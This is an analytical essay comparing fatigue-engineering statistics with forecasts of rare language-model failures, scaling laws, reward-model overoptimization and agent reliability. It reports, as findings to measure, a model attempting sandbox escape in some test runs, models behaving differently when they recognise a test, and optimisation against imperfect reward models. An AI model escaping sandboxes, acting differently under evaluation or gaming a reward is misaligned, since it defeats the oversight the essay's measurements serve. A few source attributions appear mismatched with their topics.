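With the sign as printed, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 99.6% instead of 1.7%.

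Each tenfold increase in queries divides the logarithm of the probability by 1.5. In general,

−log p = e^(b/a)·n^(1/a),

which is a power law in n, here with an exponent of −0.18. The ten highest scores span only one decade, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 in this example. Everything beyond the first two rows of the table is extrapolation.

The Gumbel distribution is again the reason to expect a straight line. When x is large, the chance that a Gumbel-distributed maximum exceeds x is close to e^(−(x − μ)/β), whose logarithm is a straight line in x. Extreme-value theory does not determine which of the three families applies to a given model and set of queries. Jones and colleagues support the Gumbel family with an analogy to training, where a language model's loss falls as a power of the compute used. They suggest that drawing more queries in search of the highest p resembles using more compute.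 They present this as intuition, and it is much weaker than a derivation.

A Gumbel limit does not guarantee a straight line over several factors of ten in frequency. The maximum of many values from a bell curve tends towards a Gumbel distribution, but the bell curve's tail still bends when frequency is plotted on a log scale. If the scores followed a standard bell curve, 1 in 100 would exceed 2.33 and 1 in 1,000 would exceed 3.09. A line through those two points on the log scale gives 4.62 for 1 in 100,000, but the true value is 4.26. Only about 1 in 500,000 would exceed 4.62.

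### How close the forecasts came

To test the method, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous substances, 10 chemical and 9 biological. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tuned to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out instructions. For each query, the team measured the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each would reply with one specific harmful sentence, a measurement that takes a single run of the model per query. They then divided the queries into separate test sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and compared each forecast with the highest probability in the deployment set.

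The alternative was a log-normal fit, which assumes that the scores of all queries follow a bell curve. The errors below are average absolute differences in base-10 logarithms, so an error of 1 corresponds to a factor of ten.

| Measure | Line through ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, all settings | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error, 100 test queries to 10,000 | 2.15 | 2.10 |
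| Average error, 1,000 test queries to 10,000 | 1.29 | 2.03 |
| Average error, 1,000 test queries to 90,000 | 1.21 | 2.51 |

An average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50. With 100 test queries, the two methods had about the same error for a deployment of 10,000, but the line had the lower error at every larger size, such as 1.33 against 2.77 at 90,000. Larger tests reduced the line's error much more than the log-normal fit's.

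The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Since the average error was a factor of 50, the other 28% must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. The 86% success rate in the paper's introduction and Anthropic's announcement covers only forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The 72% includes tests of 100 queries and extrapolations of up to 900-fold.

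Jones and colleagues note that an unbiased method would forecast too low half the time. Even the exact value of Q, the score that one in n queries exceeds, would be too low about 63% of the time, since the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds it is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n. The method was too low 34% of the time, so it tends to forecast too high, which is the safer direction. In a related experiment, the overestimate grew with the length of the extrapolation, as it would if the tail bent like that of a bell curve.

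The log-normal fit does badly because ordinary queries dominate it. A similar problem arises in estimating the size of the largest grains in metals and ceramics, which can start fatigue cracks. In *The data-driven extreme value distribution* (2026), a log-normal fit to all the grains in a sintered material gave 84 micrometres for the largest grain in a square centimetre, while extreme-value statistics gave 53. Here the log-normal fit was too high, so its errors can go in either direction.

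Sometimes the combined risk across all queries matters more than the highest risk from any single query. If each of 500,000 queries had a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be 99.3%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk from 1,000 queries with an average error of 1.3, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal fit.

The exact-sentence measure misses harmful answers that are worded differently. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and counted those containing a key term. The average error was only 0.17, partly because 500 samples can barely detect a probability below 1 in 500, which leaves little room for errors of several orders of magnitude. More usefully, the forecast was above one half in 75% of the cases where some deployment query had a probability above one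 half but no test query did.

### Queries that the test does not contain

The method assumes that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may change their queries in response to the model, and that users may put a new model to new uses. They tested extrapolation over at most three orders of magnitude, but they expect the method to extend to billions of queries with "slightly more extrapolation". Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating over six orders of magnitude from a line fitted to only one.

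Even if test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, a small test can miss a rare kind of query. If 1 query in 100,000 uses an unusual and effective trick, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none, while a deployment of a million contains about ten. A line fitted to a test with none of these queries describes only the ordinary ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that forecasts could be too low on real prompts. They tested 11 open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of user conversations. They based the score on the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for every model at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model did worst, the highest real probability was typically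 between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend from small models to large ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum did not try to replicate the original experiment because that would have required releasing potentially dangerous material. A test of 44 prompts is also less than half the size of the smallest that Jones and colleagues used. With larger tests and other scores, Schwarzer and Niekum often found the opposite error. Forecasts from 5,000 prompts to 50,000 were too high on average for four of five scores, including reply length and toxicity. Forecasts for the offensive-word score were too low when made from 1,000 prompts and too high when made from 25,000.

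In their analysis, a line through ten noisy points tends to overshoot even when the tail is exactly straight. For a tenfold extrapolation, the average overshoot equals the rise in the true line when the deployment becomes 2.2 times as large. A tail that thins out faster than exponentially adds to the overshoot, and one that thins out more slowly reduces it or makes the forecast too low. The forecast is also too low if the test is missing a kind of query. The balance of these effects depends on the model, the score and the size of the test, so the tendency to overshoot is not a dependable safety margin.

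Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned models so that a line fitted to the results of a small test would predict the worst results on a large one, instead of changing the forecasting method. This cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold on new passwords in a game where the model had to guard a password, and it made the worst leaks much less likely. Most of their task sets were artificial, and the largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters.

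Other recent work mainly improves the measurement of individual probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues Wu and Hilton's approach with a new estimator, whose results could be used as inputs to the forecasts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses 30% of its 7,725 queries to predict the worst query among the other 70%. Because the unseen set is only 2.3 times as large as the test, the result provides little evidence about extrapolation over several orders of magnitude.

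Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, suggest that the power law may reflect the variety of prompts in a collection more than the model's behaviour. The same may be true of the power laws for repeated attempts, which come from the spread between items. If they are right, a developer would need to refit the line for each new source of queries, even if the model had not changed.

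### What a steel laboratory can check

Steel can also contain a rare kind of flaw that a small sample misses. Beretta and Murakami (2001), in *Largest-extreme-value distribution analysis of multiple inclusion types in determining steel cleanliness*, warn that several types of inclusion in one steel can make the size of the largest one extremely difficult to predict. They propose sampling areas of different sizes and estimating how common each type is. A larger area is more likely to contain the rare type, so a change in the pattern as the area grows can reveal a second type. An AI developer could likewise compare the lines fitted to tests of 1,000 and 100,000 queries, though neither test would reveal a kind of query that occurs once in a billion.

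Unlike an elicitation probability, an inclusion can be seen and measured in a laboratory, though measuring it is not always simple. *The Statistical Accuracy of Neural Posterior and Likelihood Estimation* (2024) notes that a cut through the steel shows only a cross-section of the inclusion, so estimating its true size requires a mathematical model. *Recent Evaluation Procedures of Nonmetallic Inclusions in Bearing Steels* (2002) reports that ordinary microscopes have practical limits in detecting inclusions between 20 and 100 micrometres across, and recommends high-frequency ultrasound. But when a part breaks, the laboratory can often find the inclusion on the fracture surface and compare its size with the forecast. Murakami's formula relates that size to the strength of the part.

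For a language model, the quantity depends on what the tester counts. The probability of one exact sentence is easy to compute but covers only one of many harmful answers, while sampling whole answers requires many runs and a rule for recognising harm. Forecast errors also have a more direct effect than in steel, where a tenfold error in the size of an inclusion would change the fatigue limit by a factor of only about 1.5. If the elicitation probabilities of the worst queries are ten times higher than forecast, those queries will produce about ten times as many harmful answers, at least while the probabilities are small.

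Attackers can also study which queries a model refuses and write better ones, whereas steel does not change in response to inspection. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, and continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after launch. The developer could refit the line as real queries arrive. Each new forecast would extend a shorter distance beyond the data, and the data would include any new tricks users had tried.

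## Do fitted curves hold for new models and longer tasks?

Most scaling fits are applied to models or tasks other than the ones they were fitted on, whereas a developer who refits a forecast as real queries arrive is still describing a single model. Researchers fit the constants on small models and use them to plan a large one, or fit them on short tasks and use them to judge whether a system can finish a long one. Fatigue engineers take a similar step when they apply constants from a thin laboratory plate to a thick one.

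### Two answers to one budget question

Training a language model takes roughly

C = 6·N·D

arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. With a fixed budget C, a developer has to choose between a larger model and more text.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. With plenty of text and training time, the loss fell as N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling a model's size cut its loss by about 5%. With a large model and limited text, the loss fell as D^−0.095, where D is the amount of text. From fits like these they concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text only as C^0.27, where C is the computation used in training. The exponent of 0.74 that other researchers often quote from this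 study instead describes how fast the text must grow with the model to prevent overfitting.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They concluded that model size and the amount of training text should both grow as about C^0.5, where C is training compute. With 1,000 times as much compute, Kaplan's exponents give a model 155 times as large and 6.5 times as much text, while Hoffmann's increase both by a factor of 32.

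Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the split in three ways. In two of them they found the best model size for each budget from the training runs themselves, and the exponents were 0.50 and 0.49. In the remaining one they fitted a single formula to all the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is again the floor, the second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the last term is the loss added by its limited training. For a fixed C, the loss is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β, because shifting a little compute between size and training then lowers one term by as much as it raises the other. Substituting D = C/(6N) shows that the best N grows as C^(β/(α + β)). Their fitted constants give an exponent of 0.46.

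They then tested the recommendation on a model larger than any in the fits. An existing model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same computing budget, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

### Where the disagreement came from

Part of the difference came from the learning rate, which sets how far training adjusts the parameters at each step and which developers usually lower gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every model and took the losses for shorter training from partway through long runs. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, a model stopped partway has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends there, so short training looked worse than it was. Kaplan and colleagues also trained mostly small models, many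 with fewer than 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in the relation at larger sizes.

Another part of the difference came from how the studies counted parameters. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of the parameter count N because doing so put the results for models of different depths on a single line. By the standard formula for counting parameters, embeddings make up about 40% of the smallest model in the Chinchilla study and about 1% of the largest. Leaving them out widens the range of model sizes from about 360-fold to about 590-fold, and the same fall in loss over a wider range gives a smaller exponent. Two fatigue laboratories would disagree in the same way if one measured cracks from the edge of a hole and the other from its centre, since the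 offset matters only while the crack is short.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports the size of this effect in two earlier studies. Pearce and Song found that counting embeddings raised α from 0.135 to 0.366, and Porian and colleagues found that counting the model's output layer raised it from 0.072 to 0.152. If β is 0.366, Pearce and Song's change lowers the exponent of model size from 0.73, Kaplan's figure, to 0.50, Hoffmann's figure. The match is partly luck, because that value of β comes from a different study, but the choice of what to count can evidently produce a disagreement this large.

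### The refit of Chinchilla

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the three-term fit. They recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each run's model size and training compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour.

| Constant | Published fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Model-size exponent, α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
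| Data exponent, β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent of best model size in C | 0.454 | 0.513 |

The uncertainty in the published fit was also wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent in the last row. An interval that narrow would take about 600,000 training runs, and they probably had fewer than 500. One of their lead authors later confirmed that the fitting program had used the average error instead of the total, so it stopped before it reached the best constants. It also stopped early on the resampled data used to estimate the uncertainty, so the answers barely varied. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which shifts the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

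With the published constants, the best use of Chinchilla's computing budget is a model with 41 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. The refitted constants give 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 18 tokens per parameter. This is close to the model Hoffmann and colleagues built and agrees with their other two methods.

Following the published constants would have wasted little computing power. According to the refitted formula, a model with the best split between parameters and tokens could match the 41-billion-parameter model with about 11% less computing power. It could match Gopher, which had about one token per parameter, with half the computing power. The loss changes slowly near the best split, so a poor estimate of the constants can still give a good plan. These comparisons assume that the formula holds well beyond 16 billion parameters, the size of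 the largest model in the fit.

Schaeffer and colleagues reached a similar view by deliberately changing the parameter counts. Three plausible ways of counting, which differed by up to 15%, all left the best ratio near 20 tokens per parameter. But when they shifted every model's count up or down by a fixed number, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 and the best ratio changed with the budget.

### Many curves through the same points

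Better curve-fitting software helps only partly, because curves that fit the same data equally well can differ widely beyond it. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the three-term formula in the usual way to four published collections of training runs, then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest budget in the data, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computing power required to reach a given loss.

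Some of that spread came from poor optimisation, because the usual procedure left the fitting error 2% to 180% above its lowest possible value. But on artificial data, two curves within 1% of the lowest error still differed 75-fold. Mlodozeniec and Frei could prove how wide the range was only for formulas with three constants. For the four real collections, they relied on a search that may have missed more extreme curves, so the true ranges could be wider.

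The factors are so large because loss falls slowly with computing power. With Besiroglu's constants, the part of the loss above the floor falls as C^−0.18 under the best split, so halving it takes about 49 times the computing power. Two curves that predict nearly the same loss at a given computing power can therefore give very different estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss.

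This helps to reconcile the result with a successful forecast by Marin, a project that develops language models in the open. Marin's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* reports that the team registered a forecast of the final loss of its largest run in advance, using a fit to runs that took 300 times less computing power. The actual loss came within 0.2% of the forecast. If Delphi's loss behaves like Chinchilla's, that error corresponds to a difference of roughly 10% in computing power. The figures are the developers' own, but registering the forecast beforehand makes it a much stronger test than a good fit to finished runs. Runs from the same project were among the four collections in *Ambiguous Fits*, so other constants might have fitted nearly as well and given a different forecast. Marin also used the same recipe for its small and large models, which gives the constants the best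 chance of carrying over.

Researchers have not settled on the formula either. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several formulas to low-compute runs and compared their predictions with 112 high-compute runs that the fits had not used. A version that raises the sum of the size and data terms to a further power had an average error of 0.60%, and the Chinchilla formula's error was 3.9 times as large. Barkeshli and colleagues found that their fitted constants nearly always depended on which window of the data they used. The constants also depend on the training text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues in which better training data lowered the best number of tokens per parameter.

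Theory explains what the three terms mean but does not supply their exponents. Kaplan and colleagues note that some of their constants depend on how they divided text into tokens and so have no fundamental meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an overview of deep learning theory, warns that a fitted power law "does not identify the mechanism by itself" and recommends judging a scaling law by its predictions for runs at the scale where developers will make decisions. None of these studies offers a formula like Hertzberg's for crack growth that would give a rough estimate for a new training recipe before anyone trained a model with it.

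### Optimising too hard against an imperfect reward

Developers often improve a language model by training it against a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human judges. Because the reward model is imperfect, an answer can score well without being good. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when the optimisation goes too far. Human judgements are expensive, so they treated a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, and optimised answers against the smaller models' scores. As the optimisation continued, the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell.

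They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. If the system writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the gain in gold reward is

R = d·(α − β·d).

If reinforcement learning adjusts the model itself to raise its score, the gain is

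R = d·(α − β·log d).

Here α and β are constants unrelated to the exponents in the loss formula. The α term is the gain optimisation would bring with a perfect reward model, and β measures how quickly the model's imperfections reduce that gain.

With best-of-n sampling, both constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. With reinforcement learning, one α fit every size, while β fell as the reward model grew. A researcher who has measured several sizes can therefore interpolate the constants for a size in between.

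An error in β affects the two formulas very differently. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Suppose α is 1 and β falls from 0.25 to 0.20 when a developer switches to a larger reward model. The best-of-n peak moves from 2 to 2.5, while the reinforcement learning peak moves from 20 to 55. A developer who kept the old β would stop reinforcement learning far too early, and one who used 0.20 when β was still 0.25 would train far past the peak. The slope of the reinforcement learning formula also grows without limit as d approaches zero, so the formula cannot be exact at the start of training.

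Later studies changed the conditions more. Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, combined the scores of several reward models cautiously. The decline in quality nearly disappeared for best-of-n selection and shrank for reinforcement learning, so the constants depend on how the developer combines reward models as well as on their size. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that learn directly from human preferences, without a separate reward model. Quality still rose and then fell, and the reinforcement learning formula from the original experiments described the results, but only after the researchers refitted its constants to the new data.

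### Agents on longer tasks

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by taking one action after another, such as running a program or searching the web. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, summarises an agent's ability by its time horizon. Kwa and colleagues at METR gave agents tasks of many lengths, mostly in software, and measured each task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. They fitted a curve of success rate against the logarithm of that time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%.

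The curve of an agent's success rate against task length is the closest thing in AI to a fatigue life curve, with task length in place of cycles. Users usually need an agent to succeed far more than 50% of the time, so the shape of the curve at short task lengths matters more to them than the horizon, the length at which success falls to 50%.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent's hazard rate, its chance of failing in the next moment, is constant per minute of human time. Success then halves with every additional horizon's worth of length, like the decay of a radioactive element:

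S = 2^(−t/h),

where S is the success rate, t is the task length and h is the 50% horizon. METR's own fit is a log-logistic curve,

S = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where β, another new constant, sets the steepness. When β is 1 or less, the hazard rate that this curve implies falls as tasks get longer. The table compares the two curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 1,000 minutes, taking β as 0.8.

| Success rate | Task length, constant hazard | Task length, log-logistic curve |
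|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 minutes | 1,000 minutes |
| 80% | 322 minutes | 177 minutes |
| 90% | 152 minutes | 64 minutes |
| 99% | 14.5 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes | 11 seconds |

Beyond the horizon, the log-logistic curve instead predicts the higher success rate. For a task of 10,000 minutes, it predicts 14%, while a constant hazard predicts 0.1%. A test with most of its tasks near the horizon provides little evidence about success rates on much shorter or much longer tasks.

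Ord changed his view in *Hazard rates for AI agents decline as a task goes on* (2026), after analyses with a more flexible curve suggested that the hazard rate falls during a task. If he is right, an agent that has worked for an hour without failing is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was in the first minute, unlike a metal part with a growing crack, which becomes more likely to fail over time.

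### What repeated runs can show

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a single-run curve cannot support Ord's later conclusion because, as with repeated attempts, an average over easy and hard items hides what happens on each one. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but at any length half of the tasks have a half-life of 100 minutes and the other half 10,000 minutes. Going from 100-minute to 200-minute tasks then lowers the average success rate by 13 percentage points, from 75% to 62%. Going from 400 to 800 minutes lowers it by only 4 points, because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks. The hazard seems to fall although it is constant on every task. Zhao shows that constant hazards can produce any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less in this way, and that rising hazards can too.

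Running the agent twice on each task adds the missing information. In Zhao's model, a constant k determines how the hazard changes within a task. The hazard falls if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. The chance that both runs succeed on tasks of length t equals the chance that one run succeeds on tasks 2^(1/k) times as long. With β at 0.8, the three cases below have identical single-run curves.

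| Hazard within a task | One run succeeds at the 50% horizon | Both runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Falling, k = 0.8 | 50% | 33% |
| Constant, k = 1 | 50% | 36% |
| Rising, k = 2 | 50% | 43% |

If the hazard rises, success on any one task goes from likely to unlikely over a narrow range of lengths. The average curve can then be shallow only if tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. In that case, two runs of the same task usually end the same way.

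Zhao applied this to METR's published runs, in two releases with 170 and 228 tasks. In the main analyses, no model's 95% interval indicated a falling hazard. In the older release, the intervals for all five of the strongest models indicated a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. The evidence was weaker in the newer release. The intervals indicated a rising hazard for three of the five strong models that allowed the comparison between batches, and for none of the ten strong models when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people.

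The result depends on several assumptions that the data cannot confirm. Two runs of a task must be independent given its difficulty, but runs launched together may share a fault. Difficulty must also have the same spread at every task length. Interpreting k as a hazard also requires a one-hour task to resemble the first hour of a ten-hour task. Otherwise, a k above 1 may only mean that difficulty for the agent grows faster than human time. AI assistants did much of the derivation, which Zhao reports having checked personally. The step from one run to two takes only a line of algebra, so the mathematics is less of a concern than the assumptions.

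The steepness, β, in Zhao's fits also carries over poorly between releases. In the older release, 15 of the 32 eligible models had a β above 1, including GPT-5 at 1.11, but only one of 20 did in the newer release. With a horizon of 1,000 minutes, a β of 1.11 gives a task length of 16 minutes for 99% success, five times the length for a β of 0.8.

### Varying the length and the kind of task

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested reliability directly by running ten open models on 396 tasks, split equally among software, web research and document processing. Each field had equal numbers of tasks that would take a person up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, or more than 2 hours. The researchers ran each model on each task three times under each of two set-ups, for 23,392 completed runs. Because many long tasks ended in partial success, they gave credit for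 each part the agent completed correctly.

On software tasks the score fell from 0.90 for the shortest group to 0.44 for the longest, while on document tasks it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A curve fitted to software tasks would be a poor guide to office work. Human time does not put different tasks on one curve as K did for Paris's panels, because two tasks that take a person equally long can affect an agent very differently. Khanal and colleagues found that the number of steps an agent needs can differ greatly from what the human time suggests.

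They also cite an earlier benchmark on which GPT-4o completed 61% of customer-service tasks on a single attempt and 25% of the tasks on all eight attempts. If it had the same 61% chance on every task, it would have completed only about 2% of them on all eight. As in Zhao's analysis, the agreement between runs shows that the tasks vary widely in difficulty.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) varied the length of one kind of task, which comes closer to the experiment that Zhao's assumptions call for. In the most realistic version, an agent had to follow a hidden chain of links by inspecting one item at a time. The open model Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded on chains of two and four links, but it succeeded 87% of the time with eight links and 13% with sixteen. If the chance of failure per link were constant, 87% at eight links would imply 76% at sixteen. Nearly all the percentages are multiples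 of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 trials per length, but that is enough to rule out 76%.

Mittal nevertheless concludes that a constant chance of failure per step fits best overall, in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and takes this as a sign that the hazard rises. This is weak evidence because agents in the study rarely recovered from a mistake. Even if the chance of a first mistake were the same at every step, average accuracy would drop because more runs would have gone wrong by the last third. The hidden-chain results are better evidence of a rising hazard, at least for some models.

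### How long a fitted constant stays useful

In 1996, Oldersma and Wanhill compared reports on the aircraft alloy 2024-T3 that were up to 38 years old, and the alloy was still in use. A new alloy needs new tests, but engineers can then use the results for decades.

Kaplan's exponents for dividing a training budget lasted 26 months before Hoffmann's replaced them. Agents change faster. Khanal and colleagues cite METR's finding that the 50% horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The fitted rate of improvement therefore more than doubled within a few years. Published tests lag behind new models. Mittal's paper appeared in August 2026, but its nine models included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024.

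Refitting a training-loss curve for each new model takes little computing power. Marin reports that the small runs behind its forecast used about a three-hundredth of the computing power of the largest run. Refitting a time horizon takes more human work, because someone has to do the tasks to time them. A 1,000-minute task takes one person about two working days, and more capable agents have to be tested on longer tasks.

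## Could a neural network failure be given a scatter factor?

An engineer who doubts a fatigue curve can still use it by dividing the predicted life by a scatter factor. A developer whose fitted constants go out of date within months might want to do the same. A factor of 4 works for landing gear because engineers know how gears fail, have measured how much similar gears differ, and test them under loads that resemble service. If the margin is too small, they can reduce the stress. A scatter factor for a neural network would also need a known failure mode, a measured spread, a test that resembles use, and a load that the developer can reduce.

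### Failure, spread and resemblance

After a fatigue fracture, a laboratory can examine the broken surface, find where the crack began, and group the failure with similar ones. Language model testers usually define a failure before the test, so the known failures are mostly the ones somebody thought to measure. Some of these have a clear rate. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted programs, in 1.5% of test runs.

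Biroli fitted a standard deviation of 0.76 to the success rates of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. With that value, the scatter factor must be about 220 to cover all but 1 item in 1,000, compared with 4.2 for parts with a standard deviation of 0.2. The spread between separately trained versions of the same large model is harder to measure, because training is so expensive that developers seldom repeat it. Copies of a single model are identical, so an error in its estimated failure rate affects all of them, just as an error in the mean life affects every aircraft in a fleet.

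Tests resemble use less closely for neural networks than for steel. Attackers change their queries, and the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, raised this possibility in an essay described in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs when it does not recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate is 0.2%, and a factor of 10 would correct it. If it recognises 99.9%, the measured rate is 0.002%, and the factor would need to be 1,000. To choose the right factor, the developer must know how often the model recognises tests. OpenAI now recommends tracking this and setting levels that would block training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make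 training AI models safer*.

### A factor for forecasts of rare failures

The forecasts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* are a good test case for calculating a scatter factor, because the paper compares them with outcomes. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability in a deployment were off by an average of 1.7 in base-10 logarithms, or about 50-fold.

Multiplying every forecast by 50 would not make it a safe upper limit, because the average error does not show how large the worst misses are. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, an average size of 1.7 orders of magnitude would imply a standard deviation of 2.13, and only 36% of the forecasts would have been within a factor of ten. The actual share was 72%, so the errors have a narrower middle and longer tails than a bell curve.

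Even if the errors follow a bell curve, covering 95% of forecasts requires a factor of 10^(1.645 × 2.13), or about 3,200, and covering all but 1 in 1,000 requires a factor of about 3.8 million. If the forecast for the worst query is a probability of 1 in 10,000, multiplying by 50 gives 0.5% and multiplying by 3,200 gives 32%. Multiplying by 3.8 million gives a number far above 1, so that limit doesn't rule out any probability. Without an assumption about the shape of the error distribution, an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude guarantees only that at most 5% of forecasts miss by more than 34 orders of magnitude.

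A usable bound would require knowing how the underestimates are distributed, especially the largest ones. Underestimates made up 34% of all the forecasts. If they also made up 34% of the misses of more than tenfold, about 1 forecast in 10 would be more than ten times too low, but the published averages aren't enough to confirm this.

A scatter factor would also need many independent cases. Jones and colleagues drew many test sets, but all of them came from queries about the same 19 substances, put to four related models. This resembles testing many specimens from a few batches of steel. If the 19 substances count as 19 independent cases, we can be only 62% confident that the largest underestimate among them would cover 95% of future cases. Reaching 95% confidence takes 59 cases, as it does for specimens. The cases would also have to include queries that differ from the test queries, a change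 that Jones and colleagues did not study. They list uncertainty estimates for the forecasts as future work.

The error also depends on the quantity being forecast. For the share of queries whose chance of producing a key word would exceed a set level, the average error was 0.76 to 0.84 orders of magnitude, or six- to sevenfold. For the highest probability in a test that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, it was only 0.06, or 15%, although probabilities that start close to 1 leave little room for a large error. A factor derived from one of these measurements would be wrong for the others.

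### Why margins are cheap in steel

A scatter factor on life works because fatigue damage accumulates. Most parts fail near the mean life, so retiring them well before then prevents nearly all failures.

A system with the same chance of failing at every use has no safe early period. Retirement at the mean life divided by 4.2 leaves about 1 early failure in 1,000 among metal parts, but it would leave a 21% chance that this system had already failed. To reduce that chance to 1 in 1,000, an operator would have to retire the system after a thousandth of its mean life. At the 1.5% rate for Opus 5.5, and if runs are independent, the first escape attempt comes after 67 runs on average, and a thousandth of that is less than one run. The chance of at least one attempt is 78% in 100 runs and 14% in 10.

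Engineers can also reduce the stress, which lengthens the life of steel more than proportionally. Life varies with stress to the power −10 for the generic smooth steel and −3 for a typical cracked part. If each query to a neural network fails independently at a fixed rate, the expected number of failures is proportional to the number of queries, an exponent of 1.

| Case | Exponent | Gain from cutting the load by a factor of 1.5 | Cut in load needed for a 50-fold gain |
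|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth steel part | 10 | 58-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Part cracked from the start | 3 | 3.4-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Independent queries | 1 | 1.5-fold | 50-fold |

Increasing the cross-sectional area of a bar in simple tension by 50% cuts the stress by a factor of 1.5. If the bar is smooth, this extends its fatigue life enough to absorb an error as large as the average miss in the rare-failure forecasts. A developer would have to turn away 98% of queries to absorb the same error by limiting them.

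### What could serve as the load?

Queries correspond to cycles on a fatigue curve, and running fewer of them does not make any single query safer. At a rate of one failure per million queries, cutting a billion queries to 100 million still leaves about 100 failures, which is little help if even one is too many. Keeping the chance of any failure at 1% would mean stopping after 10,000 queries.

Limiting how often one user can retry a refused request also has a weak effect when many of the requests are difficult. With an exponent of 0.4, within the range fitted to repeated attempts on commercial models, an attacker who succeeds on 90% of requests within 10,000 attempts each would still succeed on about 51% within 100.

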